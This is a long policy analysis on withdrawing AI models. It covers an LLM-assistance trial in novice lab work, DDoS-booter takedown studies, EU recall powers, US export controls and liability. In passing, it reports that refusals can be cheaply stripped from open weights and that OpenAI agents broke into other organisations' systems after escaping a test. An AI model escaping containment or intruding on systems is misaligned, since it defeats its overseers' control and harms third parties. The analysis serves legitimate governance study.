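Biology has no equivalent of a software patch. Governments can control dangerous materials and prepare treatments, but they can't change how cells grow so that old instructions stop working. Someone who has saved a model's written explanation can use it indefinitely.

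Laboratory work also takes hands-on skills that are hard to learn from text alone, such as keeping samples free of contamination, judging by eye whether cells are healthy, and working out why a step has failed. A model can coach people by answering questions as they work and commenting on photographs of their results. Withdrawing the model ends the coaching, but people keep any skill they have already gained.

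Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured the effect of this kind of help on novices' laboratory work. From June to August 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to work alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the others could use only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

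The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The core task with the highest success rate was growing cells, which 68.8% of the AI group managed, compared with 55.3% of the other group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant when the researchers counted only participants who had attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and got slightly further through most of the other procedures.

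The group without AI was in roughly the position novices would be in if every AI model were withdrawn. Withdrawing only one model would take away less, so the trial suggests that withdrawing one of the mid-2025 models would have made little difference to how many novices completed the core tasks.

However, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group finished them, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the researchers later pooled the results from all five tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, where a value below 1 would mean that AI hindered people.

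### What the trial means for later models

All of this evidence concerns models more than a year old. Some of the AI group's setbacks came from the models, which often recommended the wrong genetic sequences or materials. A more accurate model would make fewer of these mistakes, and people are also getting better at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate for the most advanced models, or for models connected to automated laboratory equipment.

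Other obstacles may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and were given their materials. A novice working alone would have to obtain both, and a better chatbot would not remove all of these difficulties.

The trial also involved only novices. Trained biologists can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions, so the same model might help them much more. But they also need less coaching, so it is unclear whether they or novices would lose more if the model disappeared.

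The researchers had switched off the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions, so a novice using an ordinary public app in 2025 would probably have received less help than the people in the trial. The small effect is therefore more reassuring about the hosted models of that time, but not about later open-weight models, which people can run without such filters.

### Answers and continuing assistance

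When a model is withdrawn, users keep the answers it has already given them but lose its further help. How much this sets them back depends on how often they need to return to the model.

In the trial, the models were most useful for growing cells, where they could give step-by-step instructions that a participant could have saved in the first week. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is weak evidence that the early instructions mattered more than the later conversation. A better test would take the model away from some participants halfway through. If newer models are much better at working out why an experiment failed, losing one mid-project would matter more than it would have in 2025.

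Hacking also involves both kinds of help. A finished exploit is an answer that the attacker keeps. An AI agent that moves through a company's network and reacts to what it finds provides continuing help, which the attacker loses if the host shuts the model down.

Rapid repairs can turn a one-time need for a model into a continuing one. If a browser's maker fixes flaws every few weeks and its users install the updates, an attacker has to keep going back to a model for new flaws, so withdrawing the model takes away something the attacker still needs. By contrast, a method for breaking widely used cryptography could keep working for years after a single conversation with a model.

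Withdrawing a model also interrupts ongoing help only until the user finds another source. Someone who has saved a long conversation can paste it into another model and carry on. If the second model is nearly as good, the interruption may last a few minutes.

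## Police takedowns of DDoS-for-hire websites

Nobody has measured, with a good comparison group, how much harm an AI withdrawal prevents or how long the effect lasts. The closest well-measured case is a series of police operations against websites that sell cyberattacks, where customers pay a few dollars to have a target knocked offline. The techniques stay public after police seize a site, so the operations test whether removing convenient access reduces harm when the attacks are still possible.

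### Attacks for a few dollars

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or an internet connection with so much traffic that legitimate users can't get through. Researchers call the sites that sell these attacks booters. A customer enters the target's address on a web page, and the booter launches the attack. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20. Most attacks last five to ten minutes, which is enough to disconnect an opponent from an online game or disrupt a school's online exam, but seldom enough to bring down a major site.

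Many booters send small requests to other people's badly configured servers and forge the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. These servers stay online after police seize a booter's website, and anyone else can use them. For *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues bought attacks on their own network from four booters. The attacks used 868 servers of the most effective type, out of about 9 million potentially available. The source code of many booters has also leaked, which makes a closed site easy to copy.

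### The seizures of December 2018

On 19 December 2018 the FBI announced that it had seized 15 booter domains and arrested three operators. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) estimated the effect of this operation and several earlier ones.

The researchers' main data came from decoys that pose as badly configured servers. When a booter tries to bounce traffic off a decoy, the decoy records the victim's address, whichever booter sold the attack. The count therefore still includes attacks bought by customers who move from a seized booter to another one. They also collected the running attack totals that booters publish on their own sites.

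Attacks were increasing over time and varied with the school holidays, so simply comparing the weeks before and after a seizure would be misleading. The researchers instead used negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary widely. Their model estimates how many attacks to expect each week from the long-term trend and the time of year, then multiplies that number by an extra factor in the weeks after an intervention. For the December 2018 seizures, the coefficient was −0.393, which gives a factor of e^−0.393, or about 0.68. This means there were about 32% fewer attacks than expected.

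| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

The longest fall came after HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised and customers compared them. The forum's owner closed it after a call from an FBI agent, and police seized nothing. The booters could still operate, but new customers had more trouble finding one that worked.

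Some of these drops in attacks may have coincided with the events by chance. The researchers first looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected number, then linked those periods to events in the news. The largest drop, 40% for eight weeks, began around the time an American court sentenced one hacker in October 2018. It seems unlikely that sentencing one hacker deterred more people than seizing 15 domains.

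Differences between countries make it more plausible that the takedowns affected the number of attacks. After the December 2018 seizures, attacks fell by 49% in the United States but hardly at all in France, where customers may have been using French-language booters. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled after the Webstresser takedown, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led it.

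Kopp and colleagues reached a less encouraging result about the same December 2018 seizures, using traffic records from two internet providers and a major internet exchange, where networks connect. Requests to the servers that booters exploit fell sharply, in one case to about 40% of their earlier level. But they found no significant fall in the traffic that reached victims or in the number of systems under attack. One seized booter had a busy new address within three days, and its customers' old logins still worked.

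Collier and colleagues point out that this study covered only about four months and did not adjust for the season. It also counted only attacks above one gigabit per second, so it could have missed a fall in smaller ones. The decoys can't detect attacks sent directly from networks of hijacked devices, which some booters seem to have switched to by the spring of 2019.

### The seizures of December 2022 and May 2023

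Four years later, the FBI and its British and Dutch counterparts tried again on a larger scale. On 14 December 2022 they took 48 of the largest booters offline, about half of those then operating. On 5 May 2023 they seized 11, nine of which had come back after the December operation. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studies both operations.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
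|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | fell by 20–40% | no significant change |
| Duration of the effect | about six weeks at most | none found |

The researchers drew on four sources with more than 47 million attack records: two networks of decoys, alerts from customers of the security company Netscout, and the booters' own published totals. They applied the same kind of regression to each source. The next table converts their coefficients into percentages and marks statistically significant results with an asterisk. The Netscout row covers only the type of attack that booters most often use.

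| Source | December 2022 seizures | Christmas 2021, no seizures | May 2023 seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge decoys | −39%* | −37%* | +27% |
| AmpPot decoys | −43%* | +24% | −33% |
| Netscout alerts | −16%* | −18%* | +3% |
| Booters' own totals | −13%* | −9% | 0% |

The police may not have caused the whole fall in attacks in December 2022. The Christmas column shows that in two of the four sources, attacks had fallen by about as much the previous Christmas, when there was no takedown. All four sources show a significant fall in 2022, so the seizures probably had an effect, but Vu and colleagues accept that their figures may be an upper bound. The 2019 study may have the same weakness, since every Christmas in its data falls within weeks that it counts as affected by an intervention. A Christmas dip could hardly explain a fall that lasted ten weeks, but it could make the fall look deeper.

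For May 2023, the two networks of decoys give imprecise estimates in opposite directions. The Netscout alerts and the booters' own totals give much more precise estimates, both close to zero, so a fair reading is that there was little or no effect.

This doesn't prove that takedowns stop working when police repeat them. The May operation was less than a quarter of the size of the December one, and it mostly targeted operators who had already shown they would come back. The less committed operators had left by then, as 23 of the 48 booters seized in December never returned. Those who remained were also better prepared, and typically got their sites working two hours after registering a new address, compared with eight hours in December.

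The booters that returned at new addresses after December 2022 attracted 80–90% fewer visits than they had at their old ones, even though many of the new addresses differed only in the ending, such as .net instead of .com. Attacks still recovered, which Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the same researchers, attributes to a scattering of smaller services. Two booters that together reported over half of all attacks had survived both operations.

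Most of the customers seem to have had little technical skill. The seized domains redirected visitors to a police notice on the researchers' servers, which logged the visits. Only about 2% of visits came through a public proxy, a simple way to hide one's location, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. About three-quarters of the logged IP addresses were used to visit only one seized booter.

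Attacks were back to their earlier level within six weeks, even though customers like these ought to be the easiest to deter. The counts don't distinguish old customers who found another booter from new customers who replaced them, but either way the inconvenience was too brief to keep the total down.

### Warning would-be customers

The British police also ran an advertising campaign that did not involve closing websites. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people in the UK who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. According to Vu and colleagues, the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

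Attacks on British targets stopped growing while the advertisements ran, and growth did not resume until August. Collier and colleagues compared British and American trends, since people in the US did not see the advertisements. The slope of the British trend line fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. The researchers think the campaign mainly discouraged newcomers, many of whom believed that buying an attack was more or less legal.

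The result depends on a comparison with one other country. A British court also sentenced a 19-year-old in a booter case the month the campaign began, though the researchers estimate that the sentencing reduced attacks on British targets for only about three weeks.

Later campaigns were less successful. In *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (2023), Moneva and Leukfeldt evaluated seven that police ran in six European countries in 2021 and 2022. They compared the change in attacks on those countries with the change in six similar countries that had no campaign. The effects were mixed, and they concluded that the advertisements were not clearly effective in the short term. The British campaign may have worked because of something particular to that time and place, or the flat trend may have had another cause.

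### How much the takedowns prevented

A 32% fall that lasts ten weeks prevents about as many attacks as would normally happen in 3.2 weeks, or 6% of a year's total. A 30% fall that lasts six weeks prevents about 3.5% of a year's total. The true figures would be lower if customers postponed some attacks instead of abandoning them. Some customers may have done so after the December 2022 seizures, because the Cambridge decoys recorded more attacks once the fall ended than before it began.

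Reducing DDoS attacks for only a few weeks is still useful. A teenager who can't disconnect an opponent from an online game tonight probably won't still want to in six weeks. Police also time many takedowns for Christmas, when more people are playing online games. A delay helps less against someone who wants to steal a particular company's files, because that person can wait.

The weekly counts may miss slower changes. Vu and colleagues found that people on HackForums were more worried about arrest than they had been five years earlier, and far fewer claimed that booters were legal. Some operators tried to sell their code and find ordinary programming work.

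The DDoS-for-hire market has nonetheless survived. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that in April 2026 police seized more than 50 domains and identified about 75,000 users. In September the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, a service that had already lost a domain in 2022.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A booter that returns after a seizure sells much the same attacks as before, but open-weight models keep improving. Six weeks after a host withdraws a model, people may be able to download a better one than any available on the day of the withdrawal. Misuse could then be higher than before the withdrawal, even if the withdrawal worked well at first.

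An AI model is much harder to replace than a booter. An operator with a copy of the code can open a new booter in hours, but even a strong developer may need months to match the best hosted model. Withdrawing a model that has no equal could therefore reduce misuse for longer than the police takedowns did.

It also matters whether the substitutes are legal. Booters have almost disappeared from Google's results, partly because the National Crime Agency asked for their removal. The agency also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered, so customers can't be sure that the next site they try isn't run by the police. Someone who loses access to an AI model can open an account with a well-known competitor in minutes, with no reason to fear a police trap. Users of most withdrawn AI models should therefore switch faster than booter customers, and a larger share of them should switch. Nudify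 sites may be an exception, because the European Union has moved to ban them. However, an AI competitor may have safeguards against misuse, which a booter lacks because its business is selling attacks.

The large police operations also combined seizures with arrests and public warnings. Collier and colleagues say it is an open question whether a takedown needs arrests to be effective. Quietly retiring a model involves no arrests or public warnings, so the falls in these studies may be larger than withdrawal alone would achieve.

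The studies also count attacks without measuring the damage each one does, and attacks vary enormously in size. The ordinary attacks that Kopp and colleagues bought in 2018 averaged 1.44 gigabits per second. In March 2026, the US Justice Department and its partners disrupted several networks of hijacked devices, including Aisuru and Kimwolf. According to Akamai, a security company that took part, these two networks controlled an estimated 1 to 4 million devices, and their attacks exceeded 30 terabits per second, about 20,000 times the average traffic of the attacks bought in 2018. Some people who can do serious damage also use commercial services. The Hacker News (2026) reports that, according to Europol, skilled, well-resourced attackers could use booters to customise their operations.

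A large fall in numbers could therefore leave most of the damage in place, as with Grok's most determined users. Vu and colleagues argue that turning DDoS from a mass crime into one that only skilled people can commit would be a significant success. That is reasonable when the typical victim is a gamer who loses a connection for ten minutes. The same change would be a much smaller success against AI-assisted attacks on banks or hospitals, where skilled attackers may be the main danger.

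## Legal powers to withdraw a model, and liability for leaving it up

Police could seize the booters because selling attacks is a crime. Supplying a capable AI model is normally legal, so a government that wants one withdrawn needs a specific legal power to order it. A developer that withdraws a model without being ordered to may be considering who could sue if it left the model up.

### The European power to request a recall

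The European Union's AI Act contains the most explicit power. It applies to general-purpose models, such as Claude or GPT, which can do many kinds of task. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission "may request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's AI Office may first hold talks with the provider. If the provider of a model that poses a systemic risk offers to reduce the risk in some other way, the Commission can make that promise binding and take no further action.

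The Act lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores one of these requests. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, including DeepSeek's original R1, the powers begin in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

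The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a withdrawal as any measure "aiming to prevent" an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. A recall is any measure aiming to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. Both definitions are for AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from models. A chatbot is a system, and the model is the part that produces its answers. Article 93 uses "withdraw" and "recall" for models without defining them again, so a court would probably adapt the existing definitions.

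The definition of a recall covers measures that aim to retrieve or disable a model, whether or not they succeed, so it can apply to downloaded weights even though a provider can do neither. On this reading, a provider would have recalled a model if it deleted its own page, asked hosting sites and inference providers to drop the model, told known users to delete their copies and offered them a safer version, even if thousands of copies survived. If a recall had to succeed, the Commission could fine a company for failing to do something impossible, and a court would be unlikely to accept that.

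Even a diligent recall would miss many of the people who matter most. The definition refers to "deployers", which excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Article 93 also gives the Commission power only over providers. Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of a new one, but Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that this takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing the refusals from GLM-5.3 costs about $1,200, so it must use a tiny fraction of that computing power. The Commission therefore could not normally use Article 93 against a person who uploads a copy with the refusals removed.

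### How quickly the Commission could act

In July 2026, the European Commission set out its procedures in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand access to the weights and the servers that host it, up to the level the provider's own employees have. In an emergency, it can order a provider to keep a model off the market without first opening formal proceedings. Providers have at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings that come before a fine, but the regulation sets no such period for an emergency order.

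The Commission can issue an emergency order only if there is a risk of serious damage and evidence that appears to show the provider has broken the Act. If a company followed every rule but its model still turned out to be dangerous, the Commission could ask it to withdraw the model under Article 93 but could not issue an emergency order.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have publicly asked any provider to withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after AI agents from OpenAI had broken into other organisations' systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit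 Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that by October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents, though lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. One likely difficulty is that the Act mainly regulates models on the European market, while the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test. Taking a model off the market would not stop its developer from testing it.

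### The legal basis of the June directive

The United States has no equivalent of Article 93, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to stop access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg published the department's letter four days later. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for that concern, but finds no precedent for using it to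 require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software on a remote server is not an export. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think BIS lacks that power now.

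Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the government could argue that giving people access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because distillation lets them copy the model by questioning it. The essay objects that a company in the United States may already give a foreign national the finished, machine-readable version of a program without that counting as an export, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. If the possibility of that laborious copying doesn't turn access into an export, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't either.

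A company that had been using Fable 5 and has employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. The legal doubts did not delay taking the models offline. A company that receives such a letter is likely to comply before challenging it, because export violations carry heavy penalties.

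Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to. S&P Global (2026) also quotes Kessler saying companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Officials can therefore withdraw a hosted model within hours, on uncertain legal authority and with few checks. Speed would help if a model were about to cause a disaster, but it also makes mistakes more likely.

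### Why published weights escape export controls

American export rules generally do not cover published software and technology that anyone can obtain. The Harvard essay links this exclusion to the constitutional protection of free access to information.

Even when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a rule specifically for model weights, in January 2025, it left out published ones. Its official summary limited the rule to "certain advanced closed-weight" models. BIS never enforced the rule, and it removed the classification for model weights from the export list on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A company that sends secret weights abroad may still need a licence under other provisions.

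Export rules give the least coverage to the models that are easiest to copy. The government could stop access to Fable 5 in June, but the usual export rules would not have applied to weights like Moonshot's if an American company had published them that day.

The government could narrow the exclusion for published material, as it did in 2020, when the exclusion stopped covering files posted online for 3D-printing gun parts. A similar exception for dangerous weights might stop an American developer from publishing them, if it survived a free speech challenge. But it would have little effect on the Chinese companies that publish most of the strongest open-weight models.

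Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Computing power is the obvious candidate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, says this narrows the old position on remote use without overturning it.

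The rule won't do much to stop people from running models that are already public. It applies above 12 million units of chip performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H200s at about 15,800 units each. Eight H200s are enough to run GLM-5.3. But a Chinese developer may need thousands of chips to train its next model, so the rule might delay future open-weight releases.

MacCarthy would go further and make compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling any model in the United States, whether open or closed. That would put pressure on Chinese developers that want American customers. The proposal would also require an official safety review that can reject a model, but the current American review is voluntary.

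### Duties after a sale

A developer may also withdraw a model because it expects to be sued. In the United States, product liability is mostly a matter of state law. Judges often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary published by the American Law Institute in 1998, though they don't have to follow it.

Section 10 of the Restatement covers warnings after a sale. A seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn if a reasonable seller would have given a warning, which is the case when four conditions hold:

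1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of giving a warning.

Section 11 is much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government directive under a statute or regulation specifically required the recall, or if the seller volunteered to do one. In either case, the seller must also have handled the recall carelessly. A developer that only stops offering a model has probably not volunteered for a recall, but one that promises to get every copy deleted may have. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against the promise, even though a serious effort to reach people with copies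 would help the public.

Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, since the Restatement deals mainly with physical goods. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot to proceed where they concerned the app's design. Other courts may disagree, and victims would then have to rely on ordinary negligence.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including software that people use online, and applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. They can claim for death, injury, recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Only individuals can claim, so a bank that loses money in a hack can't use the Directive.

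Under the Directive, a manufacturer's liability depends largely on whether it still controls the product. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, directly or through someone else. During that time, it can't escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after launch if the cause was its own software or the lack of a necessary safety update. A host clearly has this control until it shuts the model down. Someone who has published weights can offer a new version but can't install it on other people's computers. According to the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing update when the owner failed to install the one supplied.

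American developers might also worry that a withdrawal would look like an admission of fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence partly protects them. If a company takes a safety measure after someone has been harmed, the victim can't use that measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The victim may still use it for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies that it was.

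Europe's Directive gives companies less protection. Under it, courts must take a recall or other safety measure into account when they decide whether a product was defective, but the measure doesn't create a presumption of defect. If a company withdraws a model in both markets, a European court could therefore consider evidence that an American jury would not hear.

### One flaw, three decisions

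Suppose a hosted model sometimes recommends a dangerously high dose of a children's medicine. Its developer discovers this on 1 March and switches the model off two days later. Another company had already distilled the model into its own, which learned the same mistake. In June, a parent follows advice from that company's app and a child becomes seriously ill.

The family would have a weak claim against the original developer. The app and the model inside it are another company's products, and the Restatement's duties concern products that the seller itself supplied. Under the European Directive, the company that trained the second model would ordinarily count as its manufacturer. If the original developer knew who had copied its model, it could easily have given a warning, but a court probably would not find that it had a duty to.

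Rule 407 would not help the developer, because it covers only measures taken after the injury and the developer withdrew the model three months before the child became ill. The family could therefore use the withdrawal as evidence that the developer knew about the flaw. That evidence would probably do little harm to the developer's case, because it would also show that the developer acted within two days.

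If the developer had left the model online, anyone harmed while using it after 1 March would have a much stronger claim, because the developer knew about the danger, could contact its account holders and could have stopped supplying the model at any time. In many American states, a jury could also award punitive damages if it found that the developer had consciously ignored the risk. A European court could hold the developer liable for failing to supply a safety update while it still controlled the model.

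The case of the child harmed by the other company's app would depend on when the distiller copied the model. If the distiller had finished collecting answers in February, switching the model off in March would not have prevented the injury. The family could at least argue that the developer's delay made the copy possible if the distiller had collected the answers in April, but its decision to release an untested medical app would still be a serious obstacle to that argument.

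The developer would be most exposed to legal claims over a copy if it had published the weights itself. If the app's maker had downloaded them in February, the developer would have supplied the defective model, and deleting the file on 3 March would not undo that. American law probably wouldn't require a recall, but it might well require a warning. The developer couldn't identify everyone who had downloaded the file, but it could post a notice on the model's page and write to the inference providers it knew about. An honest app maker would have good reason to act on such a warning.

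Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, losing control of the copies would not excuse a developer for a flaw that was already there when it released the weights. But the Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That exception would normally cover a hobbyist, but it is less clear whether it covers a company that gives weights away partly to attract customers to its paid service.

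All of these claims are harder to win if the person using the copy is a criminal. American courts often hold that a deliberate crime by someone else breaks the link between a company's conduct and the harm, unless the company should have foreseen it. The European Directive doesn't excuse a manufacturer merely because a third party contributed to the damage, but the victim still has to show that the model was defective. A model with the same safeguards as its competitors may not count as defective. Warnings don't help either, since the criminal already knows that the model is dangerous.

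### Whether liability protects the public

In the first version of the example, withdrawing the model protected the developer from later claims by its own customers but did not help the child. Sceptics can reasonably say that this is typical, because a company that withdraws a model to limit its liability will do nothing more once its lawyers are satisfied, and the copies will continue to harm other people.

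The usual reply is that liability mainly affects what developers do before they release a model. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would earn the developer $50 million, but there is a one in ten chance that copies will cause $1 billion in harm. If the developer expects to pay for all of that harm, its expected cost is $100 million, so it will do better to keep the model on its own servers or test it until the risk is lower.

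That argument works only if the developer remains liable for the copies. Suppose instead that deleting the file would end its liability, and that the developer would delete it after 5% of the harm had occurred. The expected cost would then be $5 million, and the developer would publish. Rewarding withdrawal too generously therefore encourages developers to release models in ways that are hardest to withdraw. It makes more sense to limit a developer's liability when it promptly shuts down a hosted model, but hold it responsible for flaws in weights it chose to publish.

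A developer's expected liability will often be much lower than the harm. A victim has to find out which model was involved, which is hard when the culprit used a private copy. Many developers of open-weight models are in China, where an American or European judgment may be difficult to enforce. A small company can't pay $1 billion, so the threat of a judgment that large deters it little more than the threat of a smaller one that would also bankrupt it. Liability will probably have the most influence on large Western companies that host their models, which can also withdraw them most easily.

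Liability can also discourage useful releases. A developer that is liable for misuse but receives only a small part of the benefit its model brings to hospitals or software maintainers may hold back a model that would have done more good than harm. And if liability depended only on what developers knew, they would have a reason not to look for flaws. The Restatement reduces this problem by also counting what a seller reasonably should have known.

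Some evidence suggests that legal pressure changes how developers release models, though it comes from export controls, not lawsuits. According to Mayer Brown, two weeks after the June directive another American developer gave its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. That company was releasing hosted models in a country whose government had just shown it could shut one down. A developer in Beijing that planned to publish its weights would have had much less reason to wait.

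## Signals, precedents and complicity: reasons to withdraw that do not depend on stopping the copies

A developer may withdraw a model because it fears a lawsuit or a government order, whether or not the withdrawal protects anyone. Some people think a developer can also have moral reasons to withdraw a model when copies remain elsewhere. Withdrawal might let the developer show that it considers a use of AI unacceptable, avoid taking part in a harm, or set an example for others.

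### What a withdrawal expresses

According to expressive theories of law, what an official act means can help make it right or wrong, apart from its consequences. In *Expressive theories of law*, Adler cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's example of a society that might insist on an anti-discrimination law for expressive reasons, even if it did not know whether the law helped members of minority groups.

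By 1996, in *On the Expressive Function of Law*, Sunstein was more cautious. Some critics disliked emissions trading because it treats the environment as an ordinary good with a price, but Sunstein did not think this was a good objection if trading could save billions of dollars and protect the environment equally well. He still held that laws can change behaviour through what they express, especially by shaping social norms.

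Adler accepts that messages have effects. Even someone who cares only about satisfying people's preferences will agree that a government should say something if saying it does the most good. But Adler denies that the meaning of a law matters in itself. On this view, if nobody behaved or felt any differently after a company withdrew a model, the withdrawal's message would not be a reason for it.

Adler explained in a later reply to critics that his critique covered only theories about the linguistic meaning of legal decisions. Two of those critics, Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes, answered that they largely did not wish to defend such theories. Someone could still argue that a company treats women with contempt if it keeps offering a tool that undresses them in photographs, whatever message anyone takes from it. However, all of these theories concern official acts, and it is less clear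 that a private company can condemn anything on society's behalf by deleting a file.

X's paywall for Grok sent the wrong message but seems to have greatly reduced the number of sexualised pictures. Refuge, the domestic abuse charity, made much the same complaint about it as Dan Kahan, another scholar whose work Adler discusses, makes about replacing prison with fines. Kahan objects that a fine can suggest that an offender may break the law but "must pay for the privilege". A stern announcement that left the free tool running would have sent a better message but had a much worse result. Most victims would presumably prefer the paywall, which supports Adler's view that effects matter more than messages.

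### How a message could change behaviour

If the value of a message lies in its effects, withdrawing a model while copies remain has value as a message only if it changes what somebody does. Law professor Richard McAdams describes how law can change behavior without punishing anyone, by helping people coordinate and by giving them new information (University of Chicago Law School, *Why Do People Obey the Law?*).

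*Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (McAdams and Nadler, 2008) illustrates coordination with drivers in a new society that has no custom about which side of the road to use. They will probably follow a rule that names one side, even if there is no penalty and they don't respect the authority that made it. The rule lets each driver predict what the others will do, but its effect depends on them all wanting to drive on the same side.

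A base model is more useful to hobbyists who build image generators if other people are making add-ons for it, so each hobbyist has a reason to switch models when the others do. A prominent withdrawal could start such a switch even if every copy of the old model survived. It would have much less influence on someone planning to break into a bank, who can use a model whether or not it is popular.

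Hosting companies are harder to predict. Those that worry about their reputation may be willing to drop a dangerous model if their competitors do too, in which case an official announcement might be enough to get them all to act. But small providers that compete on price would probably rather keep hosting it and take the customers that others turn away. If so, an announcement won't work without penalties.

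Coordination can also lead people to a worse option. Gulati, writing about McAdams's work, considers a product that becomes more valuable as more people use it. If a government endorses an inferior version, people may settle on it and find it hard to leave. Hobbyists who abandoned one image model could similarly settle on another that was easier to misuse. This is a reason to name a safer replacement when withdrawing a model, as LAION did with its dataset.

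The second mechanism, information, works only if people learn something new from the withdrawal. They learned nothing new from Runway's notice, and in June 2026 the government and Anthropic gave such different accounts of Fable 5 that an outsider could not easily tell what to conclude. A company that voluntarily gives up a profitable model and explains why should be more convincing, because it loses money by doing so. But if a developer withdraws a model because it is unusually good at hacking, attackers also learn from the announcement that the model is worth obtaining.

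The British police advertisements about booters provide some evidence that a message can work on its own, though later campaigns elsewhere had mixed results. But the advertisements told many customers something they did not know about the law, while nearly everyone who uses an AI model to commit fraud must already know that fraud is a crime.

### George and the weapons laboratory

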